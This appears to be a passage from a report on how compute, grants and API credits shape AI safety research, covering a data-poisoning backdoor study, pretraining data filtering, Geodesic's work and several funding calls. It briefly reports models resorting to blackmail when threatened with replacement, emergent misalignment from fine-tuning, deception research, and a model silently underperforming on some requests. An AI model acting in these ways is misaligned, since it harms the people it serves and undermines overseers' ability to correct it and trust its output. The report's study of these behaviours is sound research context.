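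| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 15–61 | 1,000 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 170–670 | 10,600 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 4,100 | 37,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 14,200 | 128,000 |

The largest models account for almost three quarters of the total of about 177,000 GPU-hours. The two smaller sizes together would have needed about 11,600, which a university group could get from an Isambard-AI Gateway award with its top-up. Those models cover a thirteenfold range in the amount of training text, from 6 to 80 billion tokens, so they could have shown that a constant share was the wrong assumption. Most of the computing time went on extending the finding to bigger models, which made it harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of small ones. That matters for a warning to companies whose models are larger still.

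Anthropic published the result, although it acknowledged that the finding could encourage attackers. It argued that publication helps defenders more, because they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen what to plant. The AI Security Institute also announced the work, in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. The decision to publish was probably easier because the backdoor was harmless and the weakness affects every developer. A company might be less willing to publish a serious flaw in its own product.

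### Removing dangerous knowledge of biology

A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model to undo its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, tested whether it helps to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. The researchers filtered out documents related to biological weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. They compared these with a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data.

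They first searched for documents containing at least two entries from a list of specialised terms, which matched about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, including many harmless ones. In another version, a small language model checked the matching documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share removed at that stage. Running the small model took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the large one. The full filtering job still used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours.

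The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards of other kinds had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a competing safeguard but had no such effect on the filtered models.

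Computing time wouldn't stop a determined attacker, since the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding enough suitable text would be harder, because experts had spent more than $200,000 preparing the material and tests used in the study. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Combining the filter with another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and information in the prompt at once. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge, so they are weak evidence about what a person could do with the model.

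The team also tried adding false information about biology to lower the model's scores further, but this gave no convincing benefit and often raised them. Publishing this result is useful because the idea had worked in an earlier test at Anthropic, and other groups might otherwise repeat the mistake.

A smaller run could have supplied part of the answer. Lee and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 500 million parameters, though they tested attacks of no more than 500 steps. But small models may know too little biology for the filter to make a difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it could answer half the questions on a standard four-option test, then stopped to save computing time for more filtering experiments. A much smaller model might never have reached that level.

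Several developers had already mentioned removing harmful material from pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured success. *Deep Ignorance* came with the models, the code and a detailed account of the method. The researchers withheld only the text they had filtered out, for safety reasons. There is a stronger case here than in the other two studies that outsiders made public something companies would have kept to themselves.

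### Which runs used Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol describes both the Geodesic study and the poisoning study as work done on the machine, but the researchers' acknowledgements support this much better for the Geodesic study.

Tice and colleagues trained on 256 GH200s, the type of GPU in Isambard-AI, and thank the Bristol centre for access. They also thank Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for support, so some of the computing may have come from elsewhere. Their ordinary model started from the unfiltered model that the *Deep Ignorance* team had already pretrained. The new pretraining came to at least three full runs, and most of it probably ran on Isambard-AI.

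In the poisoning study, Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team but don't say which experiments they ran there. They say they ran the Pythia experiments on Baskerville, a smaller public machine at the University of Birmingham. Javier Rando, who was at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the experiments that trained 72 models from scratch, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. That makes it more likely that Anthropic supplied the GPUs for the main result, though the researchers don't say so. They may have used Isambard-AI only for fine-tuning or other supporting work.

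The pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* almost certainly ran on commercial machines. The team credits Isambard only with the experiments in which they tried to restore the missing knowledge. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs they used to develop the filters. They also thank Prime Intellect, another computing company, for fixing hardware problems during pretraining, and they had a compute contract worth $476,000.

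The evidence that a large public allocation made pretraining research possible therefore comes mainly from Geodesic. The other two studies show that safety researchers can do this work when a company provides enough GPUs or a donor pays for them. But few independent groups have a partner like Anthropic or half a million dollars to spend on GPUs, and a public machine may be the only realistic option for the rest.

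### How Geodesic chose its questions

Geodesic's early team of three researchers formed in Cambridge in July 2025, the month the full Isambard-AI system opened. None of its founders had a background in pretraining. Puria Radmard was a doctoral student in neuroscience who had led work on how models might hide messages in their text. Cameron Tice had studied how to detect models that deliberately underperform. O'Brien joined through a fellowship after leading the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, and brought experience of large training runs and a working relationship with the AI Security Institute.

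Tice and colleagues say that essays by Turner and others prompted their interest in self-fulfilling misalignment and influenced the design of their experiments. Free GPU time didn't give them the idea, but it let them test it by pretraining models. A group with four GPUs would have had to use a small model or add documents to an existing one. O'Brien's arrival also mattered, because a team that had never run a large training job could have wasted much of its GPU time.

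In a request for bridge funding, Geodesic Research listed two cash grants from the previous twelve months, $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the Institute. Both went to its founders before the organisation existed. The Institute's award of about $500,000 worth of GPU time for the first quarter of 2026 was worth more than the two grants combined. At the price Tice and colleagues assumed, it would keep about 130 GPUs running all quarter, or more than 40 for each of the three researchers.

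Geodesic wrote in its funding request, "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." This was plausible given how much computing time it had, and the award of GPU time had not paid anyone to plan the experiments, write the code or analyse the results. Geodesic asked for $450,000 for six months, with about $330,000 for its researchers' salaries and the rest for someone to handle operations. The money would let Radmard pause his doctorate and work full time.

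Large experiments can also make a shortage of staff worse. O'Brien says Geodesic's more thorough way of training models on artificial documents takes considerably more effort and computing than training small adapters or using Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Results also take longer, so a researcher has fewer chances to correct a bad idea. A charity that gives a small group a very large allocation may therefore need to pay for engineers too, or the group will use the GPUs slowly or badly.

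The AGI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a philanthropic fund, then provided seed money for O'Brien's position and an operations hire. Geodesic later announced a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), although some details remained to be settled. It planned to recruit four more technical staff, in addition to two who were about to join. The Coefficient grant was also meant to help pay for computing. Geodesic still wanted another cluster to supplement Isambard-AI, though staffing may have been the main shortage in early 2026.

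At about this point, Geodesic stopped planning full pretraining runs and moved to midtraining open models, mainly NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. It plans to train good habits into such a model before reinforcement learning, then check whether they remain afterward. This addresses the weakness that OpenAI's test exposed.

Geodesic gives several reasons for the change. Its results showed that documents added late in training could work, and midtraining lets it study much more capable models, about as good as o4-mini by its estimate. It had also heard from the leading AI companies that a change to midtraining would be easier to adopt than a change to pretraining, which requires training a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers tested midtraining for a similar reason. They considered it less risky to try and therefore more likely to be adopted.

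Midtraining an existing model also takes much less computing than pretraining a new one. Nemotron uses about 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so midtraining it on 50 billion tokens would take roughly 2,200 GPU-hours at the speed Tice and colleagues achieved. Pretraining one of their much weaker models took about 20,000 GPU-hours. To pretrain a model like Nemotron on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its level of ability, Geodesic would need around 450,000 GPU-hours, more than its entire award for the first quarter of 2026. Even with an exceptional allocation, Geodesic had to choose between controlling all of a model's training data and studying a model that could do realistic work.

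The effect of the companies' advice on the decision is harder to judge, because all these reasons favoured midtraining and Geodesic could have chosen it without any advice. But Geodesic openly plans its research around what companies will use. It says it looks for simple methods that it can hand over to them, and advisers from three companies help with its research direction and experiment design: Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Korbak had worked on *Deep Ignorance* at the Institute and is the first author of OpenAI's test of Geodesic's documents. David Africa, a co-author of the original Geodesic study, represents the Institute as its research sponsor.

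There is a good argument for working this closely with companies. If advanced AI arrives soon, as Geodesic expects, a safety method can help only if the companies building that AI adopt it in time. Researchers at these companies know which experiments would convince their colleagues and which methods would be too disruptive to use. Geodesic had warned donors that its work could fail if companies changed how they train models or never adopted its ideas.

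The disadvantage is that companies' current methods can limit which questions an outside group considers worth asking. A method that works only if used from the start of pretraining might be safer, and if someone showed that it was, companies would have a reason to change their practice. Geodesic says it has no commercial stake in any method and can publish everything it learns. That protects its conclusions from commercial pressure, but its advisers' views of what is practical can still affect which experiments it runs.

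The group has already taken this new direction in a later paper. Edward James Young, in a summary of it, describes midtraining the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a specially marked mode. The aim is to confine the model's bad behaviour to that mode. An outside group could not have pretrained a model of that ability from scratch for this experiment.

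Some of the earlier questions now have fewer people to work on them. OpenAI suggested that documents added earlier in training might have effects that last through reinforcement learning. Testing this properly would require pretraining several models and then putting each through reasoning training. Geodesic had described itself as the only organisation outside the leading companies able to do pretraining safety research openly and at scale.

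## Research grants that come with computing time

The AI Security Institute gave Geodesic more GPU time than it had staff to use. Some funders try to avoid this mismatch by offering money and compute in the same grant. These funders publish calls for proposals that describe the research they want, so they decide which topics are eligible before anyone applies.

A funder can steer applicants through several parts of a call. The theme and example questions show what reviewers hope to see, while a list of exclusions removes some subjects altogether. The maximum grant and the deadline for finishing rule out projects that are too expensive or too slow. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, stated its preferences unusually clearly in a call for technical safety research. It listed 21 areas, marking its favourites with a star and those that would face a high bar with a dagger, and advised applicants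 with several ideas to avoid the areas marked with daggers. As with CAIS's exclusions, the funder has no record of researchers who read such a list and don't apply.

### Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call

Schmidt Sciences grantees were the only new outside applicants CAIS still accepted on its cluster. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a programme called the Science of Trustworthy AI. It offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to more than $5 million, all lasting one to three years. It was most interested in the larger projects and preferred joint proposals from several laboratories.

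The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims:

- Explain and predict misalignment, in particular why a model that behaved well in training pursues something else under pressure, in new conditions or over a long interaction.
- Develop tests that measure what they claim to measure and predict behaviour in real use, along with training methods that change what a model learns and not only what it says.
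- Find ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them, and study the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

Each aim comes with a list of questions, which need very different amounts of computing. One is whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, which a researcher can study by sending the model prompts through an API. Another is how the mix of training data affects what a model learns, and a team may have to pretrain several models to find out.

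Applicants could request either money for compute or time on Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources. They could also get API credits and help from professional software engineers. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences provided GPU time through CAIS, but its 2026 calls don't mention CAIS. That would fit with the reported shrinking of the CAIS cluster, although it hasn't linked the two.

The size of a grant limits which experiments a team can run, even when the funder also offers compute. Pretraining twelve models of 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $660,000 at October 2026 prices. A team with the largest of the smaller grants, $1 million, would have about $340,000 left for everything else, including up to three years of salaries. The same runs would take 13 percent of a $5 million grant.

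Schmidt Sciences also ruled out several subjects that CAIS had supported. CAIS especially favored work on how well language models resist attacks, but the trustworthy AI call excludes searching for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) unless the work contributes to a basic science of robustness. It also excludes policy research and work on safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A group that had used CAIS's GPUs to study jailbreaks would therefore have had to reframe its work or seek support elsewhere.

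### The separate interpretability call

The trustworthy AI call also excludes projects that are only about interpretability. Schmidt Sciences ran a pilot programme for those, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. The pilot offered the same choice between money for compute and machine time, but didn't list software engineers or API credits among the benefits, though API credits would be of limited use for interpretability.

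The interpretability programme is narrower than its name suggests. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. New methods should also outperform those that don't use the model's weights, because otherwise there is little practical reason to look inside the model.

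This is a reasonable way to find out whether interpretability is useful, but researchers have to establish what a model "knows" before they can call a false statement deceptive, and they have no reliable way to do that yet. The lie-detector study on the CAIS cluster avoided this problem by instructing the model to lie. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition intended to provide a harder test, in which the teams using interpretability tools will not know in advance which deceptive behaviours they are looking for.

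The two calls leave little room for interpretability research unrelated to deception. The function-vector study by Todd and colleagues, for example, would probably fail the trustworthy AI call because it was almost entirely interpretability, and it would fail the interpretability call because it had no direct connection to deception. Researchers who want to understand models in general, and expect practical uses to follow later, would have to add a deception experiment to qualify. Schmidt Sciences says that good results from the pilot could lead to a much larger investment, so the pilot's focus on deception could affect interpretability funding for years.

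Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to both calls in summer 2026. In mid-November its home page featured no awards from either call, but the page shows only selected news.

### What Schmidt Sciences funded earlier

Awards from two earlier rounds are public. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme, averaging about $370,000 each. The programme offered compute from CAIS and API access from OpenAI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The recipients included well-known researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who is also on OpenAI's board.

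A month later Schmidt Sciences opened a call on inference-time compute, the extra computing a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 per project for 12 to 18 months. It again included CAIS compute and OpenAI credits, but excluded research on pretraining or later training unrelated to the theme. Twelve pretraining runs would also have cost more than the largest grant. One recipient, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, received $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). She is studying whether language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a preferred conclusion.

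Schmidt Sciences has not reported in its announcements how many of these projects used the compute. The project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* do show how the subjects changed between the rounds:

| Word or phrase in the title | 27 earlier projects | 20 inference-time projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents, including multi-agent systems | 12 | 1 |
| Reasoning or chain of thought | 0 | 13 |
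| Pretraining | 1 | 0 |

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Only one project title mentions pretraining, and it concerns how the effects of safety measures change with scale. Other projects may have trained models without saying so in their titles.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a similar fund, the Alignment Project, with governments, charities and companies. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. When one fund is this large, researchers have few other places to take an idea it doesn't fund.

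The original funders included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and British public bodies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total.

UK AISI's Alignment Project grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also promised compute from Amazon's cloud, with the amount decided case by case. Cloud credits are useful here because UK AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, so a group that rents GPUs with its grant money has to pay the bill first and wait to be reimbursed. A small nonprofit may not be able to afford that.

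The guidance gave two broad goals, which were to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers had to say on the application form which priority area their project mostly addressed. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines include cryptography, computational complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve), cognitive science and benchmark design, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, described its approaches on the AI Security Institute's website as seeking provable guarantees of alignment, and much of that work needs mathematicians far more than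 GPUs.

The funders could also influence topics after researchers applied. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to revise their proposals with a research sponsor assigned by UK AISI. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, and each funder could score them by its own criteria, so Anthropic, for example, could favour projects it found useful. There is no public record of how the funders scored the proposals.

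More than 800 applications came from 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's announcement mentions mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among their fields, but doesn't break the awards down by topic or give the number that included compute.

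The three projects it describes in detail have very different needs:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users and what happens if its designers make it forget things. Most of this is theory and should need little compute.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make training easier to predict and control. They plan to test it "at meaningful scale", so they will need to train models.
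- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It also tracks how trustworthy web data is. The compute this takes depends on how much of the system LawZero trains itself.

UK AISI chose these examples to show the range of the 60 projects, so they aren't evidence of what share are theoretical. But they show that a fund offering cloud credits will also support work that hardly needs the credits.

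In February 2026 UK AISI said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, its page *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. UK AISI gave no reason there. The first round awarded more than £27 million, according to the same page, which was the whole sum announced in February, so the fund may have had little left.

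### What the calls cover and leave out

Schmidt Sciences has a third 2026 call, on what happens when AI agents belonging to many different people and companies interact. Google DeepMind, which announced the call with Schmidt Sciences and two other funders, put its value at up to $10 million in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Applications closed on 9 August, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gave autumn 2026 as the expected award date. The call text doesn't mention free compute, but the call is a useful comparison because the experiments it asks for could be expensive.

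| Call | Main topics | Examples of what it excludes | Work likely to need the most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, inference-time, 2025 | Safety of models that reason at length | Unrelated work on training; policy | Reinforcement learning; generating many long answers |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Preventing dangerous actions by misaligned AI | Work outside alignment and control | Training experiments; theory needs almost none |
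| Schmidt, trustworthy AI, 2026 | Misalignment; valid tests; supervising stronger systems | Interpretability alone; safeguards; policy | Training on different data or at several model sizes |
| Schmidt, interpretability, 2026 | Detecting and reducing deception | Interpretability unrelated to deception | Steering or fine-tuning very large models |
| Schmidt and partners, multi-agent, 2026 | Test environments, networks of agents, infrastructure, oversight | Single-agent safety; toy systems; purely conceptual work | Long simulations with many advanced agents |

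None of the four Schmidt calls lists data poisoning or removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining text, although teams that included UK AISI researchers published major studies of both in 2025. Schmidt Sciences says proposals don't have to match its questions exactly, so a researcher could still propose a poisoning study under the question about training data. They would have to argue that it fits, while a researcher who studies misleading chains of thought could point to a question already on the list.

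Schmidt Sciences' call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has a rule much like CAIS's ban on improving general capabilities. It excludes projects whose main contribution is a better-performing system, with safety analysis secondary. This rule is easier to apply than CAIS's because a reviewer has to judge only the project's main purpose. A safety method that also makes agents more useful could still qualify.

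### Do the funders or the GPUs set the topics?

The two earlier Schmidt rounds suggest that funders choose the topics in these programmes and compute merely supports research on them. Both rounds made the same offer of CAIS compute and OpenAI credits, so the offer can't explain why titles about reasoning went from none of 27 to 13 of 20 after the call made reasoning the theme. But reasoning models were new and attracting wide attention, so some of these researchers would have turned to them without any call. Applicants also choose titles to please a funder, so a new title doesn't always mean a new experiment.

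Free compute may draw applicants towards experiments that use it. Suppose a researcher has one idea that needs no computing and another that needs 50,000 GPU-hours, which she can't pursue without help. If a grant includes machine time on top of the money, she can choose the second idea without spending any of her grant money on computing, and she may also worry that reviewers will find the first unambitious. This effect is weaker if the funder counts machine time against the maximum grant, because every GPU-hour then leaves less for salaries. Schmidt Sciences doesn't say in the text of its 2026 calls whether it does this.

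The awards show little sign of this effect. Only one of the 47 Schmidt titles mentions pretraining. However, the CAIS cluster limited large jobs, so it could hardly have attracted people to pretraining. If it influenced their choices, it would have drawn them towards fine-tuning and other experiments that fit on a few servers, but the titles can't show whether it did.

A call for proposals can also push researchers towards expensive experiments, even if it offers no compute. The multi-agent call excludes simple games between artificial players unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. A simulation with 1,000 agents that each use a million tokens would cost about $5,000 at the average price SemiAnalysis reported paying. Running it ten times under each of four conditions would cost $200,000. The rule is reasonable because results from simple games may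 not carry over to agents with tools and memory. But it means the call restricts the kind of experiment as well as the topic, so researchers who can't pay for that kind can't compete for the grant.

On this evidence, the wording of a call for proposals probably influences a project's subject more than the offer of compute does. Compute could easily have more influence on the method, such as whether a team studying deception trains its own models or tests existing ones, but the published awards contain almost no information about methods.

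Funders could largely settle whether free machine time changes what researchers study by publishing how many GPU-hours each project requested, received and used, and whether the team chose money or machine time. If free machine time only supports work researchers already planned, projects on similar questions should use similar amounts of computing with or without it. If it draws researchers towards work that needs more computing, teams that receive it should run larger experiments on the same questions, and theorists should start adding experiments to their proposals. UK AISI could also track what the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down studied instead, although that would measure the effect of the whole grant, including the money. Asking applicants whether a grant changed their plans is less reliable. UK AISI's *Grants* says proposals to its smaller Challenge Fund should offer research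 that wouldn't happen otherwise, so applicants have a strong incentive to say that theirs wouldn't.

An experiment would show most clearly whether offering compute changes what researchers propose to study. Alignment Project applicants submitted an idea in up to 500 words, and those on the shortlist then had four weeks to develop it. In a future round, the funder could leave compute out of the call, offer it to a random half of the shortlist at the start of those four weeks, and compare how the two groups' proposals changed. With about fifty applicants in each group, only a fairly large difference would show up.

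## Working through developers' credits, open models and shared results

Researchers without a grant or time on a cluster can still run many safety experiments. AI developers give away small amounts of API credit, anyone can download an open-weight model, and a few organisations publish the output of expensive computations so that others don't have to repeat them.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

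OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of credit to spend on any of its public models within a year. OpenAI wants studies of responsible deployment, the risks of AI and its effects on society, and is especially interested in researchers with little money of their own. Staff review applications every March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credit arrives four to six weeks after a review, so someone who just misses one can wait over four months. OpenAI doesn't extend the credit's expiry date or transfer credit to a new university, but a team that needs more can apply again.

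Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also gives $1,000, and in rare cases more. It covers only safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority, while OpenAI's list of topics includes fairness and ideas from philosophy and sociolinguistics. Staff at Anthropic review applications on the first Monday of each month, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The company receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions. Neither developer gives the number of awards on its programme page, so applicants can't estimate their chances.

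At the average price SemiAnalysis reported, $5 per million tokens, $1,000 of credit buys 200 million tokens. That is enough to run the 33,000-question test from *Alignment Pretraining* 25 times. But if each attempt at a long task uses a million tokens, the same credit covers only 40 tasks with five attempts each, so the credits are much less adequate for studying agents than for running questionnaires.

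Many professors could find $1,000 in an existing grant, and both companies sell API access to anyone in a supported country. The credits probably change very little for these professors' groups, but they matter more to a student with no budget.

### What researchers can do through an API

An API is well suited to testing how models behave. In one project from the Anthropic Fellows programme, researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over their goals, models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. The researchers didn't need the models' weights, and they could only have included the leading closed models through an API.

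However, an API doesn't reveal a model's internal computations. OpenAI lists the mechanisms inside models and ways to extract knowledge they don't state among its interests, but most experiments on these topics need access that its credits don't provide. Outsiders have occasionally recovered a little of what a company keeps private. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 by analysing the probabilities that the API returned. OpenAI then restricted the feature they had used, and a single layer reveals little about how a model reasons.

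API users can't change a model's pretraining either. For several years they could fine-tune some of OpenAI's models, which led to important results. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Anthropic reports that in another Fellows project, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Much of that work used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

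OpenAI gave notice in May 2026 that it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and it has already restricted access. According to a company notice quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Anthropic's credits don't cover fine-tuning. Researchers can still repeat these experiments on open-weight models, but to find out whether a leading closed model reacts the same way, they will need special access or the developer's cooperation. OpenAI presumably made this decision for commercial reasons, but it will make one kind of safety experiment harder for outsiders, whatever their budget.

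Outside researchers also can't repeat earlier experiments on a closed model once its developer retires it, although Anthropic sometimes lets researchers use retired models at the normal price.

### The Anthropic Fellows programme

The Fellows programme offers far fewer people much more support. Fellows work on safety research for four months with a mentor from Anthropic, a stipend and about $15,000 a month for compute. The compute funding totals about $60,000, or 60 times the usual credit award. At October's transaction price for H100s, it would buy about 21,900 GPU-hours, just enough for one pretraining run like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. Most fellows don't attempt a run like that, and Anthropic says they mainly use open-source models and public APIs.

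More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Applicants don't need a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning, so the programme is open to people who would have struggled to get onto the CAIS cluster. Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship. An earlier advertisement put the figure at over 80 percent for previous cohorts, and the difference may be due to newer fellows who haven't finished their papers.

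Anthropic strongly influences what the fellows study. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. The projects have to fit the company's research priorities. Over 35 percent of past fellows have joined Anthropic full time, so a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to choose a question that its staff find interesting.

### When the sponsor is also the subject

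A developer that gives away credits decides who may study its products for free. It can choose questions that suit it and close a researcher's account.

The problem is most obvious in jailbreak research, where a researcher has to send a model many requests that break the company's rules to measure how often it complies. Neither credit programme exempts its users from those rules. Anthropic takes its usual action against any organisation whose violation rate passes a threshold, and OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they believe it suspended them in error.

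Anthropic offers two alternatives. A researcher who already works closely with one of its employees can ask that person to seek an exemption. Others can apply to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. The bounty suits someone looking for individual flaws better than someone comparing how several companies' models resist the same attacks.

The companies have a reasonable defence. Anthropic can't investigate thousands of applicants a month, and criminals would soon pose as researchers if that were an easy way to avoid the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith, a promise missing from the credit programmes. Developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who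 qualifies.

A developer can also alter the product under study. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would be less effective on requests related to developing frontier language models, and that it wouldn't notify users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but it didn't drop the restriction.

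A hidden restriction like this can ruin an experiment. A researcher testing whether Claude can carry out alignment research might conclude that it lacks the ability, when Anthropic had limited it. Making the restriction visible fixes this, but some safety work may still trigger the restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and the rest of AI research, including much alignment work, is extremely blurry. CAIS faces the same difficulty when it excludes work on general capabilities from its cluster.

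Closer access comes with conditions. Apollo Research, one of the four groups that OpenAI has let in as embedded assessors, will have a team of six at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

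Sponsorship doesn't prevent unwelcome findings, since the blackmail study came from Anthropic's own programme and reported bad behaviour in Anthropic's models. But as with CAIS's exclusions, there is no record of the questions that researchers avoided.

### From an award to permission to use it

A researcher who receives free access may still need a university's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined what public programmes tell researchers about this step. She collected 15 academic access schemes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. AI developers ran six of these, including both credit programmes for safety research. The others were the NAIRR pilot in the United States and three schemes run by universities or groups of institutions.

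Across all ten programmes, she found only three hidden requirements that a researcher's institution would have to meet, fewer than she had expected. Nine programmes stated at least one condition of eligibility, but information about what happens after an award was much scarcer. Six didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. In eight or nine, depending on how one reads the terms, it was unclear whether an award holder could go ahead without further action by the institution.

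Lavinda also followed one award at an American university, a free 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. The university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. The researcher contacted the department to ask whether the planned work was allowed and received an automatic ticket number. She had no substantive answer eighteen days later, and still had none when the paper came out. The provider had already granted access, so the delay was on the university's side.

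Lavinda, a chemist, was herself the researcher in that case, so she knew the events in detail but also had an interest in how the story came across. One case can show that such a delay happens, but not how often. The sample of programmes is small and mostly American. An AI model helped classify the documents in two separate passes. The passes agreed about duration for all ten programmes, but agreed about whether an award led directly to use for only five. The count of eight or nine is therefore much less reliable than the count of six.

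Lavinda's study does not directly address safety topics, but it shows why the effect of credits on them is hard to measure. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's credit programme had a published measure of what recipients did with their awards. Lavinda suggests that programmes record how many awards recipients use, how long recipients take to start, and whether they are still working some months later. Programmes could also record each project's topic with almost no extra work.

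### One computation for many groups

When one organisation trains a model and publishes everything it saved during training, many groups can study pretraining without paying for their own training runs. EleutherAI did this with Pythia in 2023. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Training one model of each size took about 136,000 A100-hours, as much as the CAIS cluster could provide in 22 days when it had 256 GPUs.

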